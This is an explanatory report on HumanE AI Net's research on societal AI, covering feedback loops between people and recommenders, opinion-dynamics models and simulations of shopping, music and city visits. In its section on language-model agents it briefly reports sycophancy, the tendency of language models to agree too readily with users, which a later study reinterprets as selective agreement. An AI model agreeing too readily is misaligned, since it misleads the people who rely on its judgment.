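# HumanE AI Net's research on societal AI and the collective effects of AI

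## The project, the people and the central claim

HumanE AI Net was a network of European research centers, universities and companies that worked on "human-centric" AI, meaning AI that extends what people can do instead of replacing them. The European Union funded it from September 2020. One strand of its research, "societal AI", dealt with groups, networks and whole societies rather than single users. Its researchers studied what happens to a city, a market or a public debate when many people take advice from many AI systems and all of them influence one another.

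Dino Pedreschi, Fosca Giannotti and their colleagues at the KDD Lab in Pisa were among the main contributors to HumanE AI Net's research on societal AI. The central claim is that advice that benefits each person who follows it can harm them as a group.

### A network built from small projects

The network grew out of a one-year preparatory project called Humane AI. It had 35 partners from 17 countries, according to *Europe's humane vision for artificial intelligence*, a page on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. The partners were to draft a research agenda and win support for a "flagship", the EU's name for its largest research initiatives. The University of Pisa reports that the project ran from March 2019 to February 2020 with total funding of €999,250, of which the university's share was €13,500.

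The Commission signed a large but ordinary research grant for the project on 25 June 2020 and contributed just under €12 million, according to the Polish version of its fact box in CORDIS's *Początek nowej ery współpracy człowieka i sztucznej inteligencji*. Paul Lukowicz of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, coordinated the project, and CORDIS's *Making artificial intelligence human-centric* lists 59 other participants. In the closing article, CORDIS's *Establishing a new era in human-AI collaboration*, Lukowicz compared the kind of AI the network wanted to a "cognitive exoskeleton". He also argued that designers need to know how AI affects the way people live together before they build a system.

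Project pages give different end dates for the network. KDD Lab's *HumanE AI Network* page gives 31 August 2023, as does AIoD's *HumanE-AI-Net* page on the EU's AI-on-demand platform. The Commission's fact box gives 31 August 2024, as do partners such as fortiss, a German research institute. The project was probably extended from three years to four and some pages kept the old date, though the fact box shows only the final date. The Commission last updated the fact box in January 2025, after the project had closed, so 2024 is the more reliable date. The later date also fits with a hackathon, described on AI4Europe's *Humane AI Net* page, that the network held with newer EU networks such as dAIEDGE.

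The network did its research through micro-projects. CORDIS reports that in each one, two or more partners worked together, typically for one to four months, to produce something concrete such as a paper, dataset, demo or tutorial. In the first 18 months the partners started nearly 70 micro-projects and counted 82 publications. Few of the examples in the closing article have much to do with societal AI. One team built augmented-reality glasses that show surgeons a pancreatic tumor during the operation, and another worked on estimating air quality without expensive roadside sensors. The totals cover the whole network, so they are a poor measure of its work on societal AI. The format probably still shaped that work, because a few months is enough time for a mathematical model or a simulation but rarely for a field study on a commercial platform.

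### The 2019 research plan

The strand's agenda predates the grant. *HumanE AI Concept and Research Plan* (Crowley and Lukowicz, 2019), to which Pedreschi, Giannotti and a dozen others contributed, sets out five research challenges. The fourth, "Societal AI", starts from the premise that "a crowd of (interacting) intelligent individuals is not necessarily an intelligent crowd". Its main example is car navigation.

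A driver in a traffic jam asks a navigation system for a way around it. The system suggests a side road, and the driver can easily see why. It gives many other drivers the same suggestion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the jammed highway takes 40 minutes and the empty side road 25, and that every 50 diverted cars add a minute to the side road. A driver who turns off alone saves 15 minutes. If 1,000 drivers turn off at once, the side road takes 45 minutes, and each would have been better off staying on the highway. The extra traffic also harms people who live along the side road and never asked for advice.

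Real services update their travel times, so the outcome need not be this bad. It depends heavily on how many drivers follow the advice, and the Pisa group later varied that share in simulations of navigation services. Crowley and Lukowicz also list slower effects: drivers may learn to avoid some areas permanently, which can hurt the economy of poor neighborhoods, and accidents may become more likely on roads the systems recommend heavily.

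They apply the same reasoning to opinions. Personalized content suits each reader, they argue, but can leave the public divided when it would otherwise have reached a shared view. This second example is less well supported, because nobody can observe the opinions people would have held without personalization, whereas anyone can check that a road has filled up. The strand's researchers had to rely on opinion models for that comparison.

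The chapter divides the work into four lines.

The first is "graybox" models of societies in which people and AI systems interact. Such a model usually takes part of its structure from theory and fits the rest to data. The aim was to predict what local interactions add up to, from synchronization to collapse, and to find the quantities worth controlling. The same line of research covers ways for AI systems to learn together without collecting everyone's raw data in one place. AI4Europe's *Social AI gossiping* describes one such micro-project, by Italy's National Research Council (CNR) and Central European University. Each person's device trains its own model and combines it with those of other devices, taking into account the social ties between their owners. The researchers planned to run large simulations on artificial social networks to see what models emerge.

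The second line of research, on individual versus collective goals, treats the navigation problem as a social dilemma, a situation in which private and public interests conflict. The plan calls for rules under which self-interested agents settle into an outcome that serves social objectives, such as a fair distribution of income, without losing much efficiency. Economists have long studied such rules. According to Crowley and Lukowicz, AI now lets researchers design some of the players as well as the game, including AI players that help people learn to cooperate.

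A third line of research, societal impact, covers how algorithms may strengthen echo chambers, polarization and bias. It includes a proposal to test competing technologies on people in controlled experiments before choosing one. It also covers the use of AI in government, for example to involve more citizens in decisions.

The last line of research, distributed information processing, comes from social psychology. People constantly leave some of their thinking to others. The plan draws on a theory by the psychologist Andrzej Nowak and colleagues, in which four factors determine whom people rely on and for what: trust, coherence, the importance of the issue and their own expertise. The proposal was to build AI systems that could join a group and make similar judgments, working out some questions themselves and passing others to whichever person or machine is best placed to answer. It also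 aimed to make such groups hard to manipulate.

These plans carried over into the funded network, whose research ran in work packages 1 to 5. *Agent based modeling of the Human-AI ecosystem*, AI4Europe's record of a micro-project by the University of Bologna and Central European University, lists the project under "Task 4.1", which has exactly the same title as the plan's first line. So the fourth challenge became work package 4, and presumably the other three lines became tasks in the same way. The record names the researchers but not the leader of the work package.

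The roles of the Pisa researchers are better documented for the preparatory project. The Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining (KDD) Lab is a joint group of the University of Pisa's computer science department and ISTI, an institute of CNR. Pedreschi led the university's team. CNR's *Humane AI* page lists Giannotti, then at ISTI, as CNR's project manager.

### From "Social AI" to human-AI coevolution

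In June 2023 Pedreschi and colleagues posted a preprint, *Social AI and the challenges of the human-AI ecosystem*. The word "social" also appears in the title of a book chapter, *Towards a social Artificial Intelligence* (Pedreschi, Dignum and colleagues, 2023). A later version of the preprint, retitled *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023), proposed a new field called "Coevolution AI". The final paper, *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025), dropped that label too and called for the study of human-AI coevolution, the process in which people and AI systems continuously change one another. It appeared online on 13 November 2024, about ten weeks after the grant ended.

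The paper is partly an output of the project. Its 17 authors, including Giannotti and Lukowicz, thank HumanE AI Net and several other funders. They call it a perspective article, and its purpose is to define a field. It reports no new experiment.

They build the field around recommenders, AI systems that suggest items, people, routes or content to a user. The human-AI feedback loop is at its center. For example, an online shop trains its recommender on customers' purchases. The recommender then suggests products, and some customers buy them. The next round of training treats these purchases as evidence of what customers like, although the recommender helped cause them. The new suggestions influence the next purchases, and the cycle has no natural end.

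Pedreschi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues, researchers outside the project. Each day a program sends officers to the districts with the highest predicted crime. Officers find more crime where there are more officers, and their reports lead the program to send still more officers to the same districts. In the long run the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembles the historical one. Ensign and colleagues remedied this by making the program less likely to send officers back to a district as the crimes discovered there enter its data.

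The loop is a different mechanism from the one in the highway example, though the two often occur together. Similar advice given to a thousand drivers at once can fill a side road in a single afternoon, without any retraining. The loop needs repetition, and its effects may take many rounds to build up, so evidence for one mechanism is not evidence for the other. The authors admit that evidence on the loop is thin, because the available data typically record what users chose but not what the recommender had shown them just before, and platforms do not disclose how often they retrain. A later review led from Pisa, *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), reaches much the same conclusion.

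### Four settings and a vocabulary of outcomes

Pedreschi and colleagues describe the loop in four settings. Social media has two loops, one for the posts users see and one for the accounts they follow, and earlier choices shape both. In online retail, many recommenders rely on collaborative filtering, which suggests what similar customers bought. This may widen the range of products each customer buys while steering all customers toward the same popular ones.

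The urban mapping example returns to navigation and makes the feedback loop explicit. Travel times determine the advice, and drivers who follow the advice change the travel times. If too many of them take the same "eco-friendly" route, it stops being eco-friendly. The paper also cites a real case from 2017, when Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers from congested highways into Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. This case shows that the effect can happen, but not how common it is or whether the drivers as a group lost time.

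The fourth setting is generative AI, which the final paper calls "content generation". Language models learn from text on the web, and they produce a growing share of it. In studies where models were fine-tuned on model-written text, their output drifted toward the average and lost linguistic variety. The paper calls this process autophagy, or self-eating, and distinguishes it from a second loop in the same setting, in which developers adjust a model to people's ratings of its answers.

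To compare such different cases, the authors sort outcomes by whether they appear in a single user, in an item such as a post or a product, in the recommender itself, or in the whole population. They call outcomes of the last kind systemic. These include polarization, in which a population separates into groups with distant opinions, and echo chambers, which are groups whose internal contacts reinforce the opinions their members already hold. They also include inequality, which is an uneven distribution of resources, and segregation, which is the separation of groups from each other. Concentration occurs when demand, attention or people gather on a few items or places, and on roads it means congestion.

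A filter bubble, by contrast, is an individual outcome in which the content a user sees narrows to fit their existing preferences. Model collapse affects the recommender, whose performance declines as it keeps learning from a world it has influenced.

Diversity exists at every level, and it can rise at one level while falling at another. Individual diversity is the variety in what one person consumes, and collective diversity is the variety in what everyone together consumes. If a shop persuades every customer to buy the same five unfamiliar books, each customer's reading becomes more varied, but the customers' collections become more alike. Researchers who measure only one kind of diversity can therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

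### Society-centred AI and the objection from history

Most research on recommenders tries to increase the individual user's benefit or the company's profit. Pedreschi and colleagues want to add a perspective they call society-centred AI. They argue that the feedback loop affects the well-being of societies as well as individuals, that managing it takes new scientific methods, and that the problems cannot be solved without legal and political intervention. The third claim rests on their argument that a few companies own the "means of recommendation", a term they adapt from Marx, and tune their systems for profit.

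The policing example seems to count against this third part, because a small technical correction was enough in that case. The two are consistent if the obstacle is the owner's motives. A navigation company that spreads drivers over several routes has to give some of them a slower one, and a rival that does not will look better to each user. A technical fix may therefore exist but go unused unless something other than the market requires it. The argument is plausible, but the paper offers no case in which regulation improved a systemic outcome.

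An obvious objection is that none of this is new. Technology and society have always shaped each other, as the printing press, radio and television did, and people took recommendations from librarians, friends and advertisers long before AI. The authors grant all of this. They reply that AI-based recommenders magnify at least five things at the same time:

- Pervasiveness: recommenders are part of every kind of online platform, from social media to maps.
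- Persuasiveness: with so much data on past choices, they can fit suggestions closely to each person.
- Traceability: platforms keep a lasting record of what the system suggested and what people then did.
- Speed: companies can retrain a recommender with little or no human oversight.
- Complexity: huge numbers of users and products interact.

These are differences of degree, and the paper measures none of them. The case for persuasiveness is the weakest because it rests on accurate prediction, and a system can perfectly predict what someone was about to buy without changing what they do. Pervasiveness and speed support the argument better. A librarian influences the readers of one town, while a navigation service can send every driver on a highway to the same exit within minutes, which is exactly the condition under which good individual advice goes wrong. The combination of all five also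 matters, and the authors seem to have recognized this, since the final version of this passage includes the word "simultaneously", which the 2023 version lacks.

How far the reply holds has to be judged from evidence. Pedreschi and colleagues classify the available studies as empirical or simulated, and as controlled or observational. The two distinctions are independent, so a simulation can be controlled and a study of a real platform can be purely observational.

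- An empirical study uses data from the behavior of people on real platforms, which ties it to one time and place and makes it hard to repeat, since the platforms own most of the data.
- A simulation study uses data from a model of users and recommenders, so other researchers can rerun it and change its settings, but its results depend on heavy assumptions.
- A controlled study splits users, real or simulated, into groups that receive different recommendations and compares the results, which lets researchers attribute a difference to the recommender.
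- An observational study follows users under a single recommender with no comparison group, and can cover large populations but has trouble separating cause from coincidence.

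## Mathematical models of opinion and of mixed human-AI groups

The strand's opinion models simulate debates. The researchers give each simulated person, or agent, an opinion expressed as a number, choose a rule for how agents influence each other, and then change one setting at a time. The Pisa group's main opinion model predates HumanE AI Net. Sîrbu, Pedreschi, Giannotti and János Kertész, a physicist at Central European University, presented it in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization* (2018), with support from an earlier EU project, CIMPLEX.

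### Bounded confidence with algorithmic bias

The authors started from a standard model that Deffuant and colleagues published in 2000. Each agent holds an opinion between 0 and 1, and at each step two agents meet. If their opinions differ by more than a threshold, ε, nothing happens. This is "bounded confidence", and a large ε stands for an open-minded population. If the difference is within the threshold, both agents move:

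xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ[xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]

xⱼ(t+1) = xⱼ(t) + μ[xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)]

Here μ sets the size of the step. Sîrbu and colleagues always use 0.5, so both agents end up at the midpoint.

In the original model any two agents are equally likely to meet. The Pisa version adds algorithmic bias, a platform's tendency to bring similar people together more often than chance would. Once the simulation has picked agent i, the chance that i meets j depends on the distance d between their opinions:

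pᵢ(j) = dᵢⱼ^(−γ) / Σₖ dᵢₖ^(−γ)

The sum runs over everyone i could meet. At γ = 0 distance makes no difference, and the larger γ is, the rarer meetings between distant agents become. Take an agent at 0.50 who can meet three others:

| Other agent's opinion | Distance | Chance at γ = 0 | Chance at γ = 1 | Chance at γ = 2 | Both move to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 33% | 60% | 78% | 0.475 |
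| 0.40 | 0.10 | 33% | 30% | 20% | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 33% | 10% | 2% | 0.35 |

At γ = 1, for example, the three weights are 1/0.05 = 20, 1/0.10 = 10 and 1/0.30 ≈ 3.3, and dividing each by their total gives the percentages. The last meeting would change opinions most, but the bias makes it rare, and it has an effect only if ε is at least 0.30. If all three meetings can have an effect, the agent moves 0.075 on average at γ = 0, 0.045 at γ = 1 and about 0.033 at γ = 2.

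Sîrbu and colleagues ran the model with 500 agents whose opinions were spread evenly at the start, and averaged 85 runs for each setting. They weighted clusters of opinion by size, so one large cluster and one tiny one count as barely more than one. At ε = 0.35, the unbiased population reaches consensus, but new clusters start to appear once γ reaches about 1.3. At ε = 0.32, the average is close to two clusters by γ = 1.6. At ε = 0.2, where even the unbiased population splits in two, the number rises toward three as γ increases.

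The time to settle rises much faster. At ε = 0.4 it grows roughly like exp(γ^3.4), so settling takes about 2.7 times as long at γ = 1 as it does without bias, and about 50 times as long at γ = 1.5. The slowdown appears even at ε = 1, where any agent can influence any other and the population always ends in one cluster. The paper concludes that a real population, which has limited time, might never settle. I would trust this result more than the cluster counts because it does not need the threshold.

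In the model, small populations also split more easily than large ones, and a gap in the middle of the initial opinions adds to the effect of the bias.

The word "polarization" in the paper's title could mislead, because the overall spread of opinion in the model never grows. Every meeting either brings two opinions together or leaves them unchanged, and algorithmic bias slows this narrowing or stops it early. The model therefore shows how personalization could keep a public divided, but not how it could divide a public that used to agree.

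The assumptions also nearly determine the direction of the result. If contact can only reconcile people, less contact between people with distant opinions means less reconciliation, and the simulations mainly show how much less. Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues note in *Dynamics of opinion polarization* (2022) that some researchers argue exposure to opposing views tends to backfire. If it does, a filter that hides those views could reduce polarization.

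### Adding mass media

A HumanE AI Net micro-project extended the model to news outlets. AI4Europe's *Algorithmic bias and media effects* lists the participants as Giulio Rossetti of CNR, Kertész and Alina Sîrbu, who asked, among other things, whether moderate media can counteract polarization. The project produced the paper *Mass Media Impact on Opinion Evolution in Biased Digital Environments* (Pansanella, Sîrbu and colleagues, 2023).

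An outlet in this model is an agent that never changes its opinion. After each meeting between two of the 100 ordinary agents, there is a fixed probability that an agent also meets an outlet. If their opinions are within ε of each other, the agent moves to the midpoint. When there are several outlets, the parameter γ makes an agent more likely to meet the one with the closest opinion. Pansanella and colleagues averaged 100 runs for each setting.

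A single outlet at 0.5 pulls the population together less than the researchers expected. A large moderate cluster forms around the outlet, but small extreme groups survive outside it. Without algorithmic bias, the number of clusters rises as agents meet the outlet more often. With bias, occasional contact with the outlet lowers the number of clusters, but frequent contact raises it again.

This happens because frequent contact with the outlet moves some agents out of range of others they would have drawn inward. At ε = 0.3, the outlet reaches everyone with an opinion between 0.2 and 0.8, and if contact is frequent they soon gather near 0.5. An agent at 0.1 listens only to opinions up to 0.4, where hardly anyone is left.

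An extremist outlet at 0 draws everyone in an open-minded population (ε = 0.5) to the extreme. In less open-minded populations, a stronger algorithmic bias shrinks the extremist cluster because it helps an opposing group survive. Algorithmic bias, which prevents consensus in the original model, therefore partly protects these populations against propaganda, so whether it harms a population depends on what the consensus would have been.

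Two outlets at 0.05 and 0.95 can split a population that would otherwise have agreed (ε = 0.4), and they pull opinions closer to the extremes than algorithmic bias does alone. Adding a third outlet at 0.5 does not restore agreement. At ε = 0.4, an agent at 0.3 can be influenced by both the outlet at 0.05 and the one at 0.5, so it keeps moving between them. Open-minded populations in this setting often never settle. A strong algorithmic bias reduces this movement by making meetings with the more distant outlet rare.

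Pansanella and colleagues call the work preliminary. In their model, any agent can meet any other, and all are equally open-minded and equally likely to come across the news. The outlets also never adjust to their audience, which is a significant omission for commercial media.

### Stubborn agents and breaking links

The Friedkin-Johnsen model drops the threshold and assumes that people stay partly attached to their first opinion. In the version that Biondi and colleagues analyze, opinions run from −1 to 1 and change as follows:

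zᵢ(k+1) = (1 − λᵢ)sᵢ + λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ(k)

Here sᵢ is agent i's initial opinion and zⱼ(k) is agent j's opinion at step k. The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of i's attention that goes to j, and λᵢ is i's susceptibility to influence. An agent that starts at 0.8 with a susceptibility of 0.5, and whose contacts' opinions average 0, moves to 0.4. An agent with a susceptibility of 0 keeps its initial opinion.

Biondi and colleagues, whom HumanE AI Net partly funded, call a model polarizing if some set of initial opinions leads to a higher score on a polarization index at the end than at the start. If the index is the spread around the average, the general Friedkin-Johnsen model can be polarizing, but the algorithmic-bias model without media cannot. Suppose that in the Friedkin-Johnsen model one person at 1 and two people at 0 never change their minds, while a fourth person, who starts at 0, listens only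 to the one at 1. The fourth person moves to 1, and the sum of squared distances from the average rises from 0.75 to 1. One-sided influence makes this possible. A simplified version of the model that much of the literature uses cannot produce polarization at all, and Biondi and colleagues say this has caused confusion about which findings hold for which version.

They then applied their results to the links of two real social networks, but they derived the polarizing opinions mathematically and did not measure what the users thought.

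In a micro-project, Elisabetta Biondi, Kertész and Gerardo Iñiguez of Central European University also asked what happens if links break when they are too weak to sustain disagreement. Their plan, described on AI4Europe, included agents who never change their minds, such as neutral mediators or bots spreading extremist opinions. The only output listed there is simulator code. The bibliography page *Elisabetta Biondi*, which runs to 2025, lists no paper on the version with breaking links, so there are no published results to assess.

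Researchers outside the project had already studied a similar case in *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* (2021). In its model, agents whose opinions follow the Friedkin-Johnsen model lose and gain links because of confirmation bias and a recommender that suggests friends of friends. Polarization rose noticeably only when both were present. This suggests that, at least in this model, a recommender may matter mainly in combination with users' own habits. Musco, Lechowicz and Bhalla (2023) warned that the model is highly stylized in a talk about it, *Theoretical Models for Opinion Polarization via Local Edge Dynamics*.

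### Tipping points in mixed groups

In the models described so far, AI appears only as a setting that determines who meets whom. The 2019 research plan also called for models of societies in which AI systems are members. In a micro-project, Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey built one to study whether a population reacts smoothly or abruptly as the proportion of AI agents grows (*Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition*, 2022).

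They adapted the Ising model, which physicists use to explain magnets. Each agent holds one of two opinions, −1 or +1, on a question such as whether a patient should have an operation. All agents are in contact, and they influence each other in pairs and in groups of three, for example two humans and one AI. For a single population the average opinion m satisfies

m = tanh(Km² + Jm + h)

where K is the strength of three-way influence, J the strength of pairwise influence and h a built-in leaning. With J and h at zero, the population stays evenly split until K reaches about 2.016. There the average jumps from 0 to about 0.95, which means that some 97% of agents suddenly hold the same opinion.

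With two populations, the proportion of AI agents helps determine how much each kind of influence counts, so changing that proportion can cause a similar jump. Stronger three-way influence between humans and AIs, or among AIs, lowers the proportion of AI agents needed for a jump, while stronger influence among humans raises it. When all the three-way strengths are equal, the proportion makes no difference.

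Contucci and colleagues report that "arbitrarily small changes" in the proportion can trigger a dramatic shift. This is true of any system at the edge of a jump, but the same change does very little elsewhere. The paper does not estimate how close any real group is to an edge. The equations are not specific to AI. Contucci and colleagues say the model suits other systems with several kinds of agents, and researchers have used the same class of models for immigration and health screening.

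The paper acknowledges that it describes only the state a population finally settles into, while a medical team may have to decide long before that. It argues that a simple model is enough to draw attention to a possible danger, which seems fair as long as nobody treats the model as a forecast.

Experiments can at least test the direction of influence. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study outside the project with 266 participants, people's opinions shifted slightly when they discussed a topic with a language model over several turns, while the model's answers changed significantly and the gap between the two narrowed. Each conversation involved one person and one chatbot, so the study does not test the three-way influence that causes the jumps.

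### Language models as agents

Since the grant ended, the Pisa group has replaced its numerical agents with language models that argue in words. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), Cau, Pansanella, Pedreschi and colleagues had 140 agents debate the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same after every part has been replaced. They chose it because it has no scientific answer that the models could drift toward.

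Each agent starts with an opinion on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In each debate one agent argues its position, and the other accepts, rejects or ignores the argument. The researchers still fix the size of each change at one point, but the language model's output now determines whether an agent's opinion changes. They ran the simulation with two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

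When initial opinions were evenly spread, the agents came to agree with the statement they were debating, whether it was that the ship was the same or that it was different. The preprint partly attributed this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree too readily. The published version, Cau and Pansanella (2025), *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, revised that interpretation. Agents were more likely to accept opinions that favored the statement, and they showed "neither bounded confidence nor indiscriminate agreement". The threshold central to the group's earlier model did not emerge by itself.

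In a follow-up, *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) put 100 agents on networks with five levels of homophily, the tendency to link with similar others, and ran each setting ten times. Agents running on Llama 3.2 3B moved toward agreement quickly when the two camps had many links between them and more slowly as homophily rose, which resembles the effect of γ. Agents running on Gemma 3 4B hardly moved at any level of homophily. They began to move when the researchers told them what their neighbors thought, mainly in networks with low homophily. The effect of separating the camps therefore ranged from large to almost nothing, depending on the language model and the prompt.

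Two studies from outside HumanE AI Net suggest why. In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, pairs of agents conversed, and their opinions typically moved toward a fixed point that depended on the topic. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) reports how well variants of the classic models, including Friedkin-Johnsen, predict the opinions of language-model agents. Adding a pull on all agents toward the same opinion improved the predictions most, while adding stubbornness and homophily helped comparatively little. Such agents may therefore agree more because of what their training has in common than because they persuade one another.

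This makes it doubtful that they can stand in for people. The results are more useful as evidence about groups of AI agents, but the Pisa experiments used very small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Assumptions and real data

None of the strand's papers described here fits its model to records of people changing their minds. Sîrbu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the link between algorithmic bias and polarization "has not been proven to date", and planned to apply their model to data from real social networks. The Friedkin-Johnsen model has the most empirical support. According to Biondi and colleagues, other researchers have validated it on small and medium-sized groups, and in experiments with groups of humans and AIs. Those results support the model's rule for how people weigh each other's opinions, but not a claim about how a platform affects those opinions.

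Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) made the closest check on bounded confidence in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*. They estimated users' opinions, mostly from the sentiment of their posts, in three datasets from Reddit and Twitter, and compared each user's contacts with those in randomly rewired networks. The range of opinions among a user's contacts was narrower than expected by chance, by about 0.6 standard deviations in the two datasets built from replies. The pattern was stronger in the third, which records who follows whom on contentious topics.

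This fits bounded confidence, but it shows only who interacts with whom. The study did not examine how opinions change, and people may have sought out others who already agreed with them. γ is ambiguous in the same way. A high value could describe a platform that matches similar users or users who choose similar company on their own, because the equation is identical in both cases. Telling them apart requires an experiment that changes what a real feed shows.

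The algorithmic-bias model also cannot show that each user is better off for following the recommender's advice, which is half of the strand's central claim. The model can show a population failing to agree, but it has no measure of what a user wants or enjoys, so its agents gain nothing from meeting people like themselves.

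## Simulations of shops, music services and cities

The Pisa group has also simulated shops, music services and cities, starting from records of what real people bought, played and visited. In most of these studies, a program trains a recommender on the first months of a record and then simulates the later choices. Each simulated person sometimes accepts a suggestion and otherwise chooses alone. The program adds these choices to the data and retrains the recommender every week or month. The researchers repeat the simulation at several adoption rates (the share of choices that follow the recommender). A run at zero shows what the simulated people do without recommendations.

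### Two years of shopping and listening

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated two years of purchases on Amazon and of listening on Last.fm, a service that logs the music its users play. The paper, whose co-authors include Pedreschi and Giannotti, continues the program but appeared well after the grant ended. The Amazon records came from US shoppers who volunteered their purchase histories. After dropping irregular users, the researchers had 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items from Amazon, and 366 listeners and 9,254 artists from Last.fm.

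On each simulated day, users make as many purchases or plays as they really made on that date. When they follow the recommender, they pick from its top 20 suggestions, and higher-scoring ones are more likely. When they choose alone, they pick from a list in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are the user's own past favorites and 20% are random items the user has never tried. The chance of picking item i from this list is

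P(i) = exp(Vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ/τ), with Vᵢ = c + G log(1 + sᵢ) + λ/(1 + sᵢ) + noise

Here sᵢ is the total number of times users have chosen the item, G measures how unevenly this user spreads choices over items, and λ sets a bonus for rare items. A larger τ makes the user explore more. The term c, the user's average number of choices, is the same for every item and cancels out.

With G = 0.5 and τ = 1, and without the bonus and the noise, an item with 1,000 past sales is between nine and ten times as likely to be chosen as an item with 10. Personal taste affects the choice only through the list of candidates. Popularity is therefore self-reinforcing in this model even when nobody follows a recommender.

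Barlacchi and colleagues compared eight recommenders, retrained them monthly and ran each setting five times. They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item gets an equal share and close to 1 when one item gets nearly everything, so a higher Gini means less diversity. The individual Gini measures how unevenly one user's choices are spread over the items that user has consumed, and the collective Gini measures how unevenly all users' combined choices are spread over all items. They also measured the overlap between users' histories by dividing the number of items two users have both consumed by the number that either has consumed.

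### The diversity paradox

Some earlier studies found that recommenders raise individual diversity but lower collective diversity, which researchers call the diversity paradox. Suppose four listeners each play a different artist, and all play the same number of songs. A recommender then suggests a hit by a fifth artist to all of them, and it comes to make up half of each listener's plays. Each person now hears two artists instead of one, but the largest artist's share of all plays rises from 25% to 50%.

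In October 2025, the group's paper *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues) reported this pattern for Amazon, concluding that the feedback loop increases individual diversity and reduces collective diversity. The 2026 paper added Last.fm, and its results show each half of the paradox clearly in only one of the two datasets. At the end of the two years, Last.fm listeners with higher adoption rates spread their plays much more evenly under all eight recommenders, but collective diversity changed little. On Amazon, collective diversity generally fell, and individual diversity changed little.

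The individual Gini also measures evenness, not the number of items. In the example above, every listener scores 0 before and after the hit arrives. For Last.fm, the recommender SpectralCF lowered the individual Gini although the artists gained almost no new listeners. People were dividing their plays more evenly among artists they already knew, and Barlacchi and colleagues warn against reading this as exploration.

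Their main new finding is that individual diversity fell month after month at any fixed adoption rate, in both datasets and with every recommender. Higher adoption gave users a more diverse starting point but did not stop the decline. The authors therefore call the apparent gain in individual diversity "illusory", because it appears when researchers compare adoption rates at the end of a run but disappears when they follow the same users throughout the run.

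This interpretation goes too far in one respect, because the new result shows only that recommenders did not prevent the narrowing, not that they caused it. The reported decline occurred at every adoption rate tested (0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%), including zero, where nobody follows the recommender and it cannot narrow anyone's choices. The decline at zero probably comes from the pull of popular items in the model of unaided choice, and from repeat purchases accumulating as a history gets longer. Isolating the recommender's own effect requires comparing adoption rates, and that comparison still shows equal or greater evenness at full adoption in most cases.

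### What happens to the market

The evidence for concentration on Amazon is stronger because the concentration does depend on adoption. With SpectralCF, the collective Gini rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. The overlap between users' histories more than doubled with SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2. In one comparison, coffee, the most popular item, sold 36% more at 80% adoption than at 20%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. Concentration also grew over time, but at a slowing rate, which suggests that it levels off before one item accounts for all purchases.

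The choice of recommender made a large difference. ItemKNN, which suggests items similar to those a user has already chosen, also sent purchases to mid-ranked and niche items. The difference is probably due to some recommenders suggesting far fewer items than others. In accuracy tests before the simulation, SpectralCF's suggestions covered only 1.7% of the Amazon items, or about 25. DCN-V2 and BPR covered 4% and 7%, and the other five recommenders between 39% and 71%. If everyone picks from about 25 items, demand will concentrate with or without a feedback loop. Every run includes retraining, so the study cannot separate the effect of narrow suggestions from that of the feedback loop.

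This implies that a real retailer can shift demand toward a few products through its choice of algorithm, without intending to. How much this would harm sellers is less certain. The simulated "items" appear to be product categories, since they have names like "coffee" and the raw data contain 939,082 products in 1,871 categories. More coffee sales could mean more sales for many competing brands. The model also has no prices, stock or sellers, and it fixes the total number of purchases, so one item's gain is always another's loss.

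### Where people go in a city

In *The urban impact of AI*, Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026) applied the same approach to places. The work continues the program after the grant, with support from three Italian projects, SoBigData.it, SERICS and URBAI. According to ISTI-CNR's project description, URBAI aims to design AI assistants that balance users' satisfaction against the well-being of the city.

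The researchers used check-ins on Foursquare, a location-sharing app, by 1,083 people at 23,459 venues in New York in 2012 and 2013. They trained seven recommenders on the first 210 days of data and simulated the remaining 94 days, retraining the recommenders every week. Each simulated visit keeps the time and venue type (such as restaurant) of a real visit, and the simulation determines only the specific venue.

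People who choose alone follow an established model of human movement. They try a new place with probability 0.6 × S^(−0.21), where S is the number of places they have already visited, and otherwise return to an old one, favoring those they visit most. Someone who has visited 10 places tries a new one 37% of the time, and someone who has visited 100 does so 23% of the time. When choosing a new place, people prefer areas with many venues.

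All seven recommenders made individuals spread their visits more evenly. The effect was strongest with MultiVAE, a neural network, which lowered the average individual Gini from about 0.2 to 0.09 at full adoption but raised the collective Gini by about 47%, to 0.7. Three other recommenders also raised the collective Gini, while two lowered it slightly except at full adoption. ItemKNN lowered it at every level of adoption, by about 7% at full adoption. Results for Tokyo were similar.

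Mauro and colleagues found that the additional variety came mostly from venues that were already popular. In the historical data, the most popular tenth of venues accounted for 33% of the links between people and places. Among the places people visited for the first time under MultiVAE, that tenth accounted for 57%. Different people were largely discovering the same places, as in the example of the shared hit. A comparison with unaided exploration in the same simulation would have shown more clearly how much of this was due to the recommender.

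### Income segregation and empty restaurants

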